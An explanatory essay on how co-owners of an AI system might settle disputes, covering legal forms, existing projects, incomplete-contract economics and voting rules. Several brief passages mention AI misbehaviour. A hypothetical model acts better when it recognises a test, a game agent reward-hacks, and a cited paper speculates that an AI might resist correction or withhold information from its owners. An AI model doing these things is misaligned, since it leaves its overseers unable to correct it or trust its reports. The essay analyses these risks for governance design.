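# Dispute resolution for AI systems co-owned by rival companies or states

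## Co-owned AI systems and the disputes they invite

A co-owned AI system is one that two or more companies or governments build, pay for or control together. They work together because most of them cannot fund a leading model alone, and because each has something the others lack, such as data, chips or researchers. They may still be rivals in everything else, selling competing products or belonging to different alliances, and each may want to use the system for purposes the others dislike. Dispute resolution means the rules by which the partners settle disagreements, preferably written before any arise. These rules cover who votes on what, who answers technical questions, which tribunal interprets the contract, how the system runs during a dispute, and how a partner leaves.

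A sponsor is a company or state that owns part of an AI system, or funds it in return for a say over it. Few sponsors so far are open rivals, and the existing shared projects are young. Most of what anyone can say about their disputes therefore comes from economic theory or from analogies with older joint projects in satellites, aircraft and particle physics.

### What there is to own

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the materials of AI into five layers that a group can hold in common: data, computing power, models and their weights, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Co-owners who expect disputes need a slightly different list, because they will disagree over rights as well as materials.

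- The model weights are the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. Copying them costs almost nothing, so a sponsor that has once held a copy has a power that no contract can reliably take back.
- Training code comes with a good deal of know-how. Leading labs protect both mainly as trade secrets and only rarely as patents, as Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out. A departing partner cannot unlearn a secret.
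- Data often cannot travel. Privacy law or commercial caution may keep hospital records or factory logs where they are.
- Computers have an address, and the state where they stand can regulate or seize them. The project may only be renting them.
- The right to set the system's behaviour usually means control of the specification, the written document that states how the model should behave and whose instructions it follows.
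- Revenue can go to people with hardly any control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sketches a company whose shares all carry a right to profit but have one, ten or a thousand votes each.

These pieces end up with different parties partly because training and use have different economics. The essay *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book, which takes one large effort up front, and use to printing copies as readers ask for them. Partners have good reason to train a model together but much less reason to run it together. Agreeing to own half each therefore settles very little, because a sponsor with half the shares but no access to the weights depends on its partner's goodwill.

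### Three legal forms

In a joint venture company, the sponsors set up a new company, transfer or license assets to it, and hold its shares. The new company owns the weights. Company law provides a board, a voting procedure, directors' duties, and a court of last resort, and the shareholders' agreement adds vetoes and terms of exit. A director appointed by one sponsor normally owes loyalty to the venture, which becomes awkward when the venture's interests diverge from the sponsor's.

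In an investment and licence partnership, one company owns the system. The other provides money or computing power and receives some mix of shares, a licence to use the models and a cut of the revenue. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the best-known case. Amazon, another cloud company, has invested $8 billion in the AI developer Anthropic. Strictly speaking, the partners do not co-own anything. The investor's influence over the model is limited to what its shares and contract give it, so the way the contract defines a single term can matter a great deal.

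States have a further option, the treaty organization, a body with its own legal personality that they create by international agreement. Such bodies usually enjoy immunity from national courts, and if the treaty provides no forum for disputes there may be none. The standard precedent is Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members were shareholders, and their votes followed their investment and their use of the system, with many complications. A European variant sits inside existing treaty law: Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* recommends a "joint undertaking", a type of body that Article 187 of the EU's main operating treaty allows, with ultimate control in the hands of the member countries. (CERN is the European particle physics laboratory.)

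### Facts, goals and meanings

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether a new version is safe or whether the project has reached the milestone that releases the next payment. These questions have answers, even if nobody has found them yet, and evidence bears on them. Such disputes can easily arise. Partners in Project Tapestry, a consortium that trains shared models across several countries, found in 2026 that further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use (AI Alliance, *Project Tapestry*, 2026). If a contract promised a payment once the model "reflects local values", one partner would cite the surveys to argue that the payment was due, and the other would cite the conversations to argue that it was not.

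The natural remedy is expert determination, in which a specialist gives a binding answer to a technical question without acting as a court. The specialist needs skill and access to the model. A vote of the sponsors would be a poor substitute, since they would mostly vote for whichever answer benefits them.

Partners can agree completely on the facts and still disagree about goals. After training a model together, they must decide whether to license it, run it centrally for members or publish the weights. Abecassis and colleagues leave that choice to the founding members of their proposed partnership. A government that wants worldwide influence and a government that fears misuse could read identical test results and choose differently, and no expert can tell them which is right. They need a procedure for bargaining, with votes, vetoes and side payments. Sometimes they can avoid a joint decision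 by letting each partner adapt its own version. This works for differences in language or local law, but not for publishing the weights, because once one partner publishes them, the other partners can't keep them private.

Other disputes will be about the agreement itself. For example, the licence for Meta's Llama models, whose weights others can download, prohibits most military applications. Two parties may agree on what a piece of software does and should do, but disagree about whether the licence lets them use it to schedule deliveries to an army hospital. That is a legal question, which they can take to a court or to arbitration, where a tribunal they agreed to use makes a binding decision. The same tribunal would be badly placed to judge whether a model deceives its testers.

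Real disputes usually combine disagreements about meaning, fact and goals. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines safe models partly as ones that have undergone extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, in that paper means a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) Partners could disagree about how much testing counts as extensive, which is a question of meaning, about what the tests showed, which is a question of fact, or about how much remaining risk to accept and in return for what, which is a question of goals. A sponsor that wants to slow its partner down has every reason to present a disagreement about goals as one about fact, because "we doubt the tests" sounds better than "we would rather you did not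 have this yet". Drafters can make that harder by fixing the acceptable level of risk in the agreement, so that the expert only measures the risk and does not decide how much is tolerable.

### What exists and what people have proposed

The French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), one of the newest shared projects, on 2 December 2026 in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven countries take part in the non-profit, which combines public computing time with €800 million in private pledges over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts initial funding above €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The sponsors are allies, but they include both governments and companies,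 which will not always want the same thing from a model.

Project Tapestry is further along technically. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, runs it under the slogan "One base model, many owners". Each partner receives a shared base model, trains it further on its own data without handing that data over, and sends back changes to the weights, which the core team reviews and merges. By 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models this way.

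Tapestry's organisers rely on engineering to protect partners. At a planning workshop in May, Christopher Nguyễn, one of the project's architects, said they want to do this "through the architecture and not just policy", so that nobody can join and later lose access because someone else changed strategy. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) also records discussion of review rights over each contribution and of ways to roll one back. This approach protects a partner that wants to leave with a working model. It does much less for a partner whose contribution the reviewers reject, because someone still has to decide whether the rejection was fair, and the workshop produced no procedure for that. CDO Magazine reported that a global board will govern the platform. *Project Tapestry*'s technical website lists a provisional work group that will turn governance principles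 into working rules for decisions, and another that will define what evidence must support a claim of safety or capability. If the second group succeeds, it will do much to prevent factual disputes.

The first trials revealed a source of friction. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. The organisers treat this as an engineering finding, but it could become a commercial issue once partners begin to record who contributed what, as the project promises.

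In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues for "bridge powers", their term for countries with strong researchers and substantial computing capacity, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. By their figures the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, and a single leading training run may cost $6.6 billion by 2028. Members would pool computers, talent and data and share licences, possibly in proportion to what each put in. To keep decisions fast, member states would oversee an appointed leadership with room to act, avoiding the long search for consensus that hampered some earlier projects. Abecassis and colleagues call for terms on intellectual property, covering both what members bring and what they make together, but include no procedure for settling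 disputes, perhaps because they thought it premature in a short memo. Their argument relies heavily on the members' common interests, though, and licensing in proportion to contribution invites disputes over how to value a dataset against a data centre.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more specific proposal in "Intelsat for AGI", which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026 as something close to work in progress. The project would bring together the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand with four countries that matter to chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold a bare majority of votes, enough to decide routine business but not major questions, and the founders would share control over the weights and the off switches. The draft treaty's one provision for a disputed fact is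 that an expert committee decides, if necessary, when a system has become AGI. The committee's decision would matter a great deal because the treaty is interim, and its replacement is due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

The draft has no arbitration clause. It lists enforcement of the organization's agreements among the major decisions, which members settle by a two-thirds vote. Read literally, the draft lets the other shareholders decide whether a country has broken the rules, and the accused country votes too. The outcome would depend on voting power rather than on what the agreements mean, and it would be very hard to find the largest shareholder in breach.

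Bostrom's proposal, "open global investment", would create no new institution or special tribunal. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country, would buy their shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. A dissatisfied government could vote its shares, regulate the product in its own market, press the host government through diplomacy or invoke existing international agreements. If the company's charter included a public mission, the government could sue the company in American courts for neglecting it. As a last resort, it could seize data centres on its own soil. This approach has the advantage of relying on long-established courts and company law. But several of these options depend on the host country, which is also the most likely opponent in a serious dispute. To address that danger, Bostrom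 suggests treaty protections and remote switches that a group of countries could use together.

By contrast, *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) has a section dedicated to dispute resolution. The paper proposes a United Nations treaty body that would police AGI development and coordinate a joint research programme.

None of these plans puts two open rivals in charge on equal terms. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes Washington would refuse, and foreign investors in Bostrom's plan would hold minority stakes. This may partly explain why the plans' dispute provisions are thin.

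### The case against joint projects

Some critics think that sponsors should avoid the problem by not building together at all. Their most obvious complaint is that joint projects are slow. Bostrom argues that a treaty project would take longer to set up than a company and might also move more slowly afterwards. MacAskill, who tentatively favours a joint project, lists bureaucracy as its main disadvantage compared with an all-American one, and warns that it could mean falling behind competitors or handling a dangerous system incompetently. Europe may provide an example of delay. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that a "European Frontier AI initiative" led by France, Germany and the European Commission would launch in late March. If EFAI is that project under a new name, it arrived eight months late, even though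 its sponsors were on friendly terms.

Leaks are another risk. A laboratory with staff from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, would struggle to stop espionage. Bostrom notes that espionage hardly matters in fundamental physics but could be critical for AGI, which weakens the popular comparison with CERN. Tapestry's design reduces one version of the risk, since raw data never leave their owner, but every partner receives the weights. That is acceptable for an open project but not for one whose model could help an attacker.

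Whether a joint project concentrates power depends on the alternative. It spreads control more widely than a project run by one government, which MacAskill considers a leading argument in its favour. But it may concentrate control more than several competing private companies under regulation would, by gathering the most capable systems into a single organization.

These objections conflict, because giving every sponsor a veto spreads power but slows decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) openly accepts this tradeoff. It would give countries other than the United States real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the rest from day to day. That is reasonable when one sponsor is much stronger than the others, but equal sponsors have no default leader.

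### Sponsors A and B

Suppose two sponsors, A and B, co-own an AI system. They could be companies or states. Each paid half the cost, appoints half of the governing board and has a claim to half the revenue. One version is in service and the next has finished training. The only term in their agreement about releasing a new version permits it "after appropriate safety testing".

A thinks the new version is safe to release because it passed every test that the two sponsors chose when they signed. B disagrees because the model is far more capable than anything they had in mind when they chose those tests, and B's engineers suspect that it behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. A also wants to sell the model widely for software work and is losing customers to competitors every month, while B wants to keep it for medical research and public services.

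A and B disagree about whether the model is dangerous, what it is for, and whether the old tests are still "appropriate". B's doubts and A's confidence each suit the plans of the party that holds them, so it is hard for either to take the other's evidence at face value. The board's vote is tied, and the agreement has no clause for breaking a tie.

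## Who decides what the contract leaves out

A and B's agreement doesn't cover their situation, so the outcome depends on whether either can act without the other. If releases need the board's approval, the tied vote blocks the new version. If the agreement leaves releases to whoever runs the servers, and A runs them, A can release it tomorrow. Economists call this power a residual control right, meaning the right to decide about an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover.

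*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) introduced the idea of treating ownership as the purchase of all the rights that a contract does not assign to someone else. In its simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the owner of the printing press decides. The publisher could have bought the right to a second run in advance, but nobody can list every such right, and past some point it is cheaper to buy the press. Hart later wrote in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that, as with any other good, some ways of distributing these rights are better than others.

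An agreement with such gaps is an incomplete contract. Every long agreement is incomplete, but agreements about AI will probably be more incomplete than most, because the partners must sign before anyone knows what the finished model can do. They can still limit what the holder of a decision right may do with it. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of decisions. For instance, A might be allowed to decide alone when to release a version to paying customers, but not to publish the weights.

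### How a gap discourages investment

Grossman and Hart's model has two managers and two periods. At the start, the managers sign a contract, and then each makes an investment that the contract cannot cover because no court could verify it. In an AI project, for example, a court could enforce a sponsor's promise to send fifty engineers or supply a dataset, but hardly a promise to send its fifty best engineers or to clean the data carefully.

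Later, something happens that requires a decision. Grossman and Hart imagine a power station next to a coal mine, whose coal could contain too many different impurities for the contract to cover. Once the problem turns out to be high ash content, though, the remedies are easy to describe: the mine can dig elsewhere, or the power station can modify its boiler. The two managers then bargain. Grossman and Hart assume that both know the same facts and that bargaining costs nothing, so the managers always agree on the remedy with the greatest joint value. Each manager gets their outside option, which is what they would get if the talks failed, plus half of whatever the agreement adds. If the power station owns the mine, its manager can order the mine to dig elsewhere, and so need not offer the mine's manager much.

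Both managers can foresee this when they decide how much to invest. Each weighs the full cost of investing against only part of the benefit, because some of the value it creates will go to the other side in the later bargain. The talks in the model never fail, but the prospect of failure causes all the harm, because each manager gives half the weight in its investment decision to a no-deal outcome that never happens. This is an example of hold-up, in which one side uses its partner's dependence, after the partner has invested, to extract better terms. Hold-up doesn't require bad faith, since an even split of the gains is enough to cause it.

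*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the model to many people and assets, and defines ownership more narrowly, as the power to exclude others from an asset. In its opening example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a rich customer values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. The chef expects a third of the 240, or 80, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can do without this skipper, expects half, or 120, and learns it. The customer should own the yacht, despite investing nothing, because the meal has no value to anyone else. By the same reasoning, a sponsor that supplies something irreplaceable to an AI project, such as chips that nobody else can make, has a claim to control however hard it works.

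### What A and B would invest

Suppose that A and B can each spend 4 on improving their system and that each improvement adds 6 to its joint value. (The units could be hundreds of millions of dollars.) Both investments are worth making. Let *u* be the amount that an investment adds to the investor's outside option, and *d* the amount that it adds to the partner's. The investor gets back *u* plus half of the remaining gain, 6 − *u* − *d*, which comes to

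(6 + *u* − *d*) / 2.

If each sponsor can veto any use of the system, neither can do anything alone, so *u* and *d* are both zero. Each would get back 3 after spending 4, so neither invests, and together they forgo a net gain of 4. A and B, with their evenly divided board, are roughly in this position.

If A owns the system and could get 4 from its own contribution without B, A gets back (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 and invests. B still gets back 3 and does not invest. If each sponsor instead holds a copy and could get 4 from its own contribution alone, each gets back 5 and both invest.

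Rivalry complicates the case for copies. Suppose that A, using its copy alone, would take customers from B and cost it 3. Then *d* is −3, and A gets back (6 + 4 + 3) / 2 = 6.5, which is more than the 6 that its investment adds. B would pay the excess to avoid a breakdown. This does no harm when the investment costs 4, because A ought to invest anyway. But if the investment costs 6.25, it wastes 0.25, and each sponsor would still make it regardless of what the other does. If both invest, each ends up 0.25 worse off than if neither had, but a sponsor that holds back while its rival invests loses 0.5.

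Grossman and Hart also find that owners can invest too much while non-owners invest too little. Hart and Moore point out that hold-up is then useful because it weakens an excessive incentive to invest. With mutual vetoes, A and B would get back only 3 each and would not make the wasteful investment. So rivals have a reason to want vetoes if they mainly fear racing each other, but should avoid them if they mainly fear being too slow.

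The evidence that real owners follow this logic is suggestive at best. Grossman and Hart looked at American insurance, where the asset is a list of clients. Agents who leave can take their clients to another insurer only if they own the list. In theory, agents should own the list where renewals depend on their effort, because otherwise they would have little reason to look after clients whom the insurer could lose or keep for itself. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where most policies are short and clients often reconsider, against about 12% in life insurance. That fits the theory, but it is one industry and other explanations are possible, such as differences in who pays for advertising. A client list is at least a better analogy for model weights than a coal mine is, since lists and weights are both information.

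### Joint ownership and its defenders

Hart and Moore's model counts heavily against joint ownership that requires both owners to agree. Their fourth proposition is that no more than one party should hold a veto over an asset. If A and B both hold vetoes, no group without both of them can use the asset. The asset therefore strengthens nobody's bargaining position and gives nobody a reason to invest. In the example above, giving the asset to A raises A's return from 3 to 5 and leaves B's at 3, so under this model the partners should prefer even an unequal arrangement to an equal one.

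Vetoes do no damage when neither party could use the asset alone. If the model can't run without both B's computers and A's staff, each already has a veto in practice, so writing it into the contract changes nothing. Few AI partners will stay in that position for long, because one can rent computers elsewhere and the other can hire away staff.

One compromise is to give an outsider the casting vote. Hart and Moore consider this for two parties who both need the asset but do not need each other. In the example used here, an owner could therefore get the full 6 from its contribution without the other party. With A as sole owner, A gets back 6 and B gets back 3. If an outsider holds a third vote, it bargains for a share too, so A and B each get back only 4, which barely covers the cost. Tossing a coin later to decide who owns the asset gives each an average of 4.5. Partners are unlikely to toss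 a coin for control of a powerful AI system, but a rotating chair might work similarly if neither partner could predict or arrange when the important gap in the contract would appear. The outsider's share also depends on its being free to sell its vote, so a tie-breaker on a fixed fee should cost the partners much less.

The case for joint ownership rests on situations that Hart and Moore leave out. They assume that an investment improves the investor and not the asset, so the chef learns to cook but the yacht stays the same. In a footnote they concede that if two people build a physical asset together for sale, sole ownership leaves one of them with no reason to contribute, and joint ownership may be better. AI weights look a lot like that asset. Once B's data have gone into training, A may be able to use most of what the data contributed without B's help. If A owns the system and could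 use 4 of the 6 that B contributes alone, B's return is (6 − 4) / 2 = 1. Giving B a veto would raise it to 3.

The same arithmetic applies to other investments that mostly benefit the partner. A might write documentation that lets B's engineers work independently, which would strengthen B in the next negotiation. Public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, raise a related problem. Suppose A's safety research would be worth 1 to A and 3 to B even without an agreement, because both benefit when A runs a safer system. A then gets back (6 + 1 − 3) / 2 = 2. If neither sponsor could use the research without the other's consent, A would get back 3. That is still below a cost of 4, but it would cover research that costs 2.5.

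Repeated dealings are a further defence. Suppose A and B train a new model every year under mutual vetoes, and each invests for as long as the other does. Each then earns a net 2 a year. A sponsor that holds back once earns 3 that year, because it saves its own 4 and still gets half of the 6 that its partner's investment produces. But if the partner then stops investing for good, the sponsor that held back loses 2 in every later year. This threat is effective because the partners have nothing to fall back on, which is otherwise a weakness of joint ownership. Grossman and Hart are sceptical that this defence has much to do with ownership, since a good reputation helps partners whoever owns the assets. The defence also works only while both sponsors expect to keep dealing with each other. If one sponsor believes the next model will be so capable that the sponsor will no longer need a partner,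 it has little reason to protect the relationship.

### Control that moves with events

Grossman and Hart's managers always reach an efficient decision because each can pay the other to give way. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, study a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur who has no money to make such payments. The investor cares only about profit, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as seeing her idea through. She can't pay the investor to drop a decision she hates, so it matters a great deal who is in control when the decision is made. If no contract can align their goals, they may do best to let control depend on events. With ordinary debt, for example, the borrower runs the firm as long as it makes its payments, and the lender gains power over the firm if it defaults. Venture capital contracts often shift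 control in steps, with the founders keeping more of it the better the company does.

Governments are in a similar position to the entrepreneur, but for a different reason. They have money, but no payment may be enough to compensate a government for what it sees as a threat to national security, or its rival may be unwilling to pay that much. An AI agreement could therefore define a trigger, an event that moves rights or duties from one party to another. For example, A might control releases until an agreed test shows that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, after which B would control them.

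Later economists have qualified the result. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that Aghion and Bolton's main claim for shifting control needs an extra condition. Yerramilli (2011) finds that it can be best for managers to keep control only after good performance, in a model where control also affects how likely hold-up is. But the contract in this model can depend only on an imperfect measure of the firm's condition, so it will sometimes put the wrong party in charge.

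That is a serious weakness for AI triggers, because B already suspects that the new model behaves better when it recognises a test. If B is right, a trigger based on the test would leave A in control in the case where B most wants to take over. The sponsor that could lose control also has a motive to influence the test, which is one reason to have someone else run it, or to use mechanisms that reward the parties for revealing what they know. A trigger is still probably better than the phrase "appropriate safety testing", because the partners would have to agree in advance on what would change their minds.

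### Formal and real authority

A sponsor can hold all the formal rights and still make few of the actual decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss succeeds, she chooses the one she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because their interests overlap to some extent and choosing without information could be much worse.

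A board can have all the formal authority while the project's staff have most of the real authority. For example, suppose the board learns enough to form its own view on one decision in ten, and the staff do so on nine in ten. The board gets its own choice 10% of the time. It approves the staff's choice in nine-tenths of the remaining cases, or 81% of all decisions, and in the last 9% nobody knows enough to act.

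Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains more real authority when the boss has too much to supervise or the decision is urgent. Both conditions are common in AI projects. If A runs the project and B merely votes on it, B will end up approving things it does not understand just before a launch. Placing its own engineers in the project, with full access to the model and enough time to examine it, could help B more than another board seat.

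Under close supervision, however, subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. One intermediate arrangement lets subordinates act without prior approval but allows the boss to stop them afterwards, at some expense. Because of that expense, the boss steps in only when the stakes are high. An AI project could let its operator make ordinary updates freely and let sponsors reverse them, but this works only for decisions that can be reversed.

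Having more than one boss could make oversight better or worse. When partners share the returns equally, each gets only part of the benefit of checking the staff's work and may leave the job to the others. Partners with conflicting goals have more reason to check the work themselves, so rivalry between A and B may produce better oversight than friendship would. But Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate may be able to play its bosses against each other. A project team that wants to launch could show A the sales forecasts and B the medical results, and lead each to think the other is the obstacle.

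### The model's instructions as an incomplete contract

The agreement between the sponsors is incomplete, and so are the goals developers give the AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that developers have the same problem with an AI system as an employer has when writing a worker's contract. Many systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores each action. Developers cannot think of every situation, and some of what they care about is too hard to express, so the rule will be wrong somewhere. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to circle around collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, just as economists regard gaps in contracts.

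When the agent's decisions matter more than the principal's, economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences and so has a strong reason to choose well. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the true human objective instead of a narrow task. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also learn from the network's growth, advertising revenue and press coverage, all of which would suffer if the labels were offensive. This is harder with two rival owners, because there is no single firm to sell. One owner's revenue is partly the other's loss, so a system that learned from either owner's returns would learn to favor that owner.

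Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on the law and social norms that surround contracts. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, because everyone understands that the job includes not breaking things, and a court would agree. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to fill the gaps in their instructions by consulting outside norms, as the worker does.

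They also show why a fixed list of values would not be enough. It may be right to break the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will make recovery less likely. This question of context can become a dispute when a system has two owners, because A and B may come from places with different implied terms. The partners should expect any gap in the model's instructions to reopen a gap in their own agreement.

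Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from economics the point that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one. They speculate that a capable AI system that pursues its first set of goals strategically might resist correction or withhold information that would lead its owners to change those goals. The remedies they discuss are mainly theoretical. The risk matters for co-ownership because an owner that needs its partner's consent to correct the system is less likely to do so in time.

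### Where AI departs from the theory

Economists developed these models with machines, buildings and client lists in mind, and some of their assumptions fit AI badly. One is that the partners can bargain freely and efficiently. A and B don't know the same facts, and each suspects the other of exaggerating, so they may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Hart and Moore admit that the assumption is strong, but suggest that its failure would favour much the same allocations, because the partners would then want an arrangement that required as few new agreements as possible.

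Copying is a deeper problem. In Hart and Moore's model, if the participants split into two camps, at most one can control any given asset, but with AI weights each camp can control its own copy. Ownership, in the sense of the power to exclude others, therefore means much less once a partner has a copy. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* objects more generally that property-rights theorists implicitly assume perfect enforcement, when real assets have many attributes and other people can capture some of them. For example, a sponsor may be able to stop its partner from selling access to the model but not from using it privately.

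Copies also encourage investment less than the earlier example suggested. That example assumed that each sponsor's copy let it use its own contribution, but a copy of a jointly trained model contains both sponsors' contributions. Suppose A's improvement would be worth 3 to either sponsor working alone. The two effects cancel, and A gets back (6 + 3 − 3) / 2 = 3, the same as with mutual vetoes. Copies encourage investment only when each sponsor keeps some advantage in using what it added, perhaps because it has the relevant data or staff. A sponsor might also hold back its best work from the shared version, which would defeat the purpose of the project. Who keeps which copies after a separation therefore affects how the partners behave while they are still working together.

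The asset also changes quickly. Hart and Moore assume that the physical assets already exist and ask only who owns them, but rights over today's model may be worth little once its successor arrives. In the example, a sponsor needs an outside option of at least 2 to recover its cost of 4. A copy worth 4 when new that loses half its value each year falls to 2 after one year, and after that it no longer gives the sponsor a reason to invest. Partners should therefore care more about who controls the next training run, and who gets access to its results, than about the weights they have now.

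Finally, the asset itself makes decisions. Hart and Moore argue that owning a machine gives the owner some authority over the people who need it, because they try to please the owner to keep their access. An AI system doesn't need access to itself, so owning its weights doesn't give the owner this kind of authority over it. Its behavior depends largely on its training and instructions, so a sponsor needs a say over those as well as a shareholding. The system may also hold real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. If it makes thousands of choices an hour and writes the reports by which its owners judge those choices, the owners will mostly approve what it does, whichever of them has the casting vote.

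### Dividing the rights by decision

These departures from the theory make it unwise to give one party "ownership" and hope that this settles everything else. The partners can instead allocate the residual right over each kind of decision separately. A rule of thumb based on Grossman and Hart's results is that a party should make the decisions that matter a lot to it and hardly at all to the other party. The table below applies this rule and the other arguments to a system like A and B's. Its suggestions are inferences from theory, not from experience with AI partnerships, and partners with unusual strengths or fears would reasonably choose differently.

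| Decision | Who might hold the residual right | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the next training run | The sponsor that supplies most of the research effort; the other may decline to pay | Effort is hard to write into a contract, and control over the result encourages it |
| Everyday research and engineering | The project's own staff | The sponsors rarely know enough to overrule them, and frequent interference would discourage them |
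| New uses of one sponsor's data | The sponsor that supplied the data | It is hard to replace, and it would otherwise hold back its best data |
| Adapting the model for a sponsor's own customers | Each sponsor, for its own version | The choice usually has little effect on the partner |
| Releasing a new shared version | The operator, until a failed test passes the right to the other sponsor | The partners' goals conflict, but both can observe the test result |
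| Stopping a running model | Either sponsor alone, for a few days | A short mistaken stop costs little, while an unlimited power to stop would invite hold-up |
| Changing the shared model's instructions | Both sponsors together, with the old text in force until they agree | The instructions affect every later choice the model makes |
| Publishing the weights | Both sponsors together | Neither can undo it, and it ends the power of both to exclude anyone |

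## Voting rules, vetoes and deadlock

The sponsors of a shared AI system must make some decisions jointly, such as whether to change the model's instructions or publish its weights. Their agreement needs a voting rule that determines who can approve a proposal and who can block it. It should also cover the case where no side has enough votes. Drafters often neglect this case, and the result is a deadlock in which nobody can decide and the system keeps operating as before.

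| Rule | Who can act | Who can block | When no side has the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority, one vote each | Any group of more than half the sponsors | Any group of half or more | A tie, which is common with two or four sponsors |
| Votes weighted by money or use | Sponsors whose shares add up to more than half, or a single sponsor with more than half | Sponsors who hold half or more | Exact ties are rare, but proposals can still fail for want of a coalition |
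| Supermajority of two-thirds | Sponsors with two-thirds of the votes | Anyone with more than a third | The old arrangement continues, even if most sponsors dislike it |
| Reserved matter that needs unanimity | All sponsors together | Any one sponsor | The old arrangement continues until the last objector gives way |
| Casting vote for the chair | The chair's side, with half the votes | The other side, only if it has more than half | This cannot happen unless the chair is absent or the post is empty |
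| Independent directors | One sponsor's directors plus enough independents | The other sponsor's directors plus enough independents | The tie returns if independents abstain or their seats are empty |

If a decision needs a share *q* of the weighted votes, a sponsor with at least *q* can pass it alone, and a sponsor with more than 1 − *q* can block it alone. When *q* is two-thirds, a sponsor with 40% can block a decision but can't pass one alone. Shares are a poor guide to power, though. If three sponsors hold 49%, 49% and 2%, any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal power in simple-majority votes. If they hold 51%, 47% and 2%, the sponsor with 47% has no power in those votes because the largest sponsor can decide them alone.

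A veto protects its holder only against change. Suppose B, the cautious sponsor, can veto new releases but needs A's consent to withdraw an old one. If they deadlock over withdrawal, the current model keeps running. Drafters can reverse this by making permission to operate expire every six months unless both sponsors renew it. Each sponsor still has a veto, but a deadlock now stops the model.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

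Intelsat, the satellite consortium, had one member far stronger than the rest. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed its interim agreements in 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used, and in return received service, a share of the profits and access to the technology.

Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their use of the satellite system, which they initially estimated from international telephone traffic because the system did not yet exist. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share, which began at 60.1%, by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. An AI consortium that tied votes to use would also face disputes over what to count, and a member could gain votes by running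 the model on pointless work just before use was measured. Votes based on financial contributions would be harder to manipulate, although members could still disagree over the value of any data or staff they contributed.

The agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes, so it could block any decision. But to approve fourteen important kinds of decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Europe could therefore only delay a launch that all the other members wanted.

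The members made most decisions unanimously, but the voting rules probably still mattered, with members settling beforehand when they knew they would lose a vote.

The manager was COMSAT, a private company that the United States had set up for the purpose under a 1962 law. Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the general public the other half, and the American president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT ran the system and chose outside companies to build the satellites. It also represented the United States on the governing committee, so it held most of the votes on the body that supervised it. Other members had some formal authority over important decisions but lacked the information that COMSAT's staff had.

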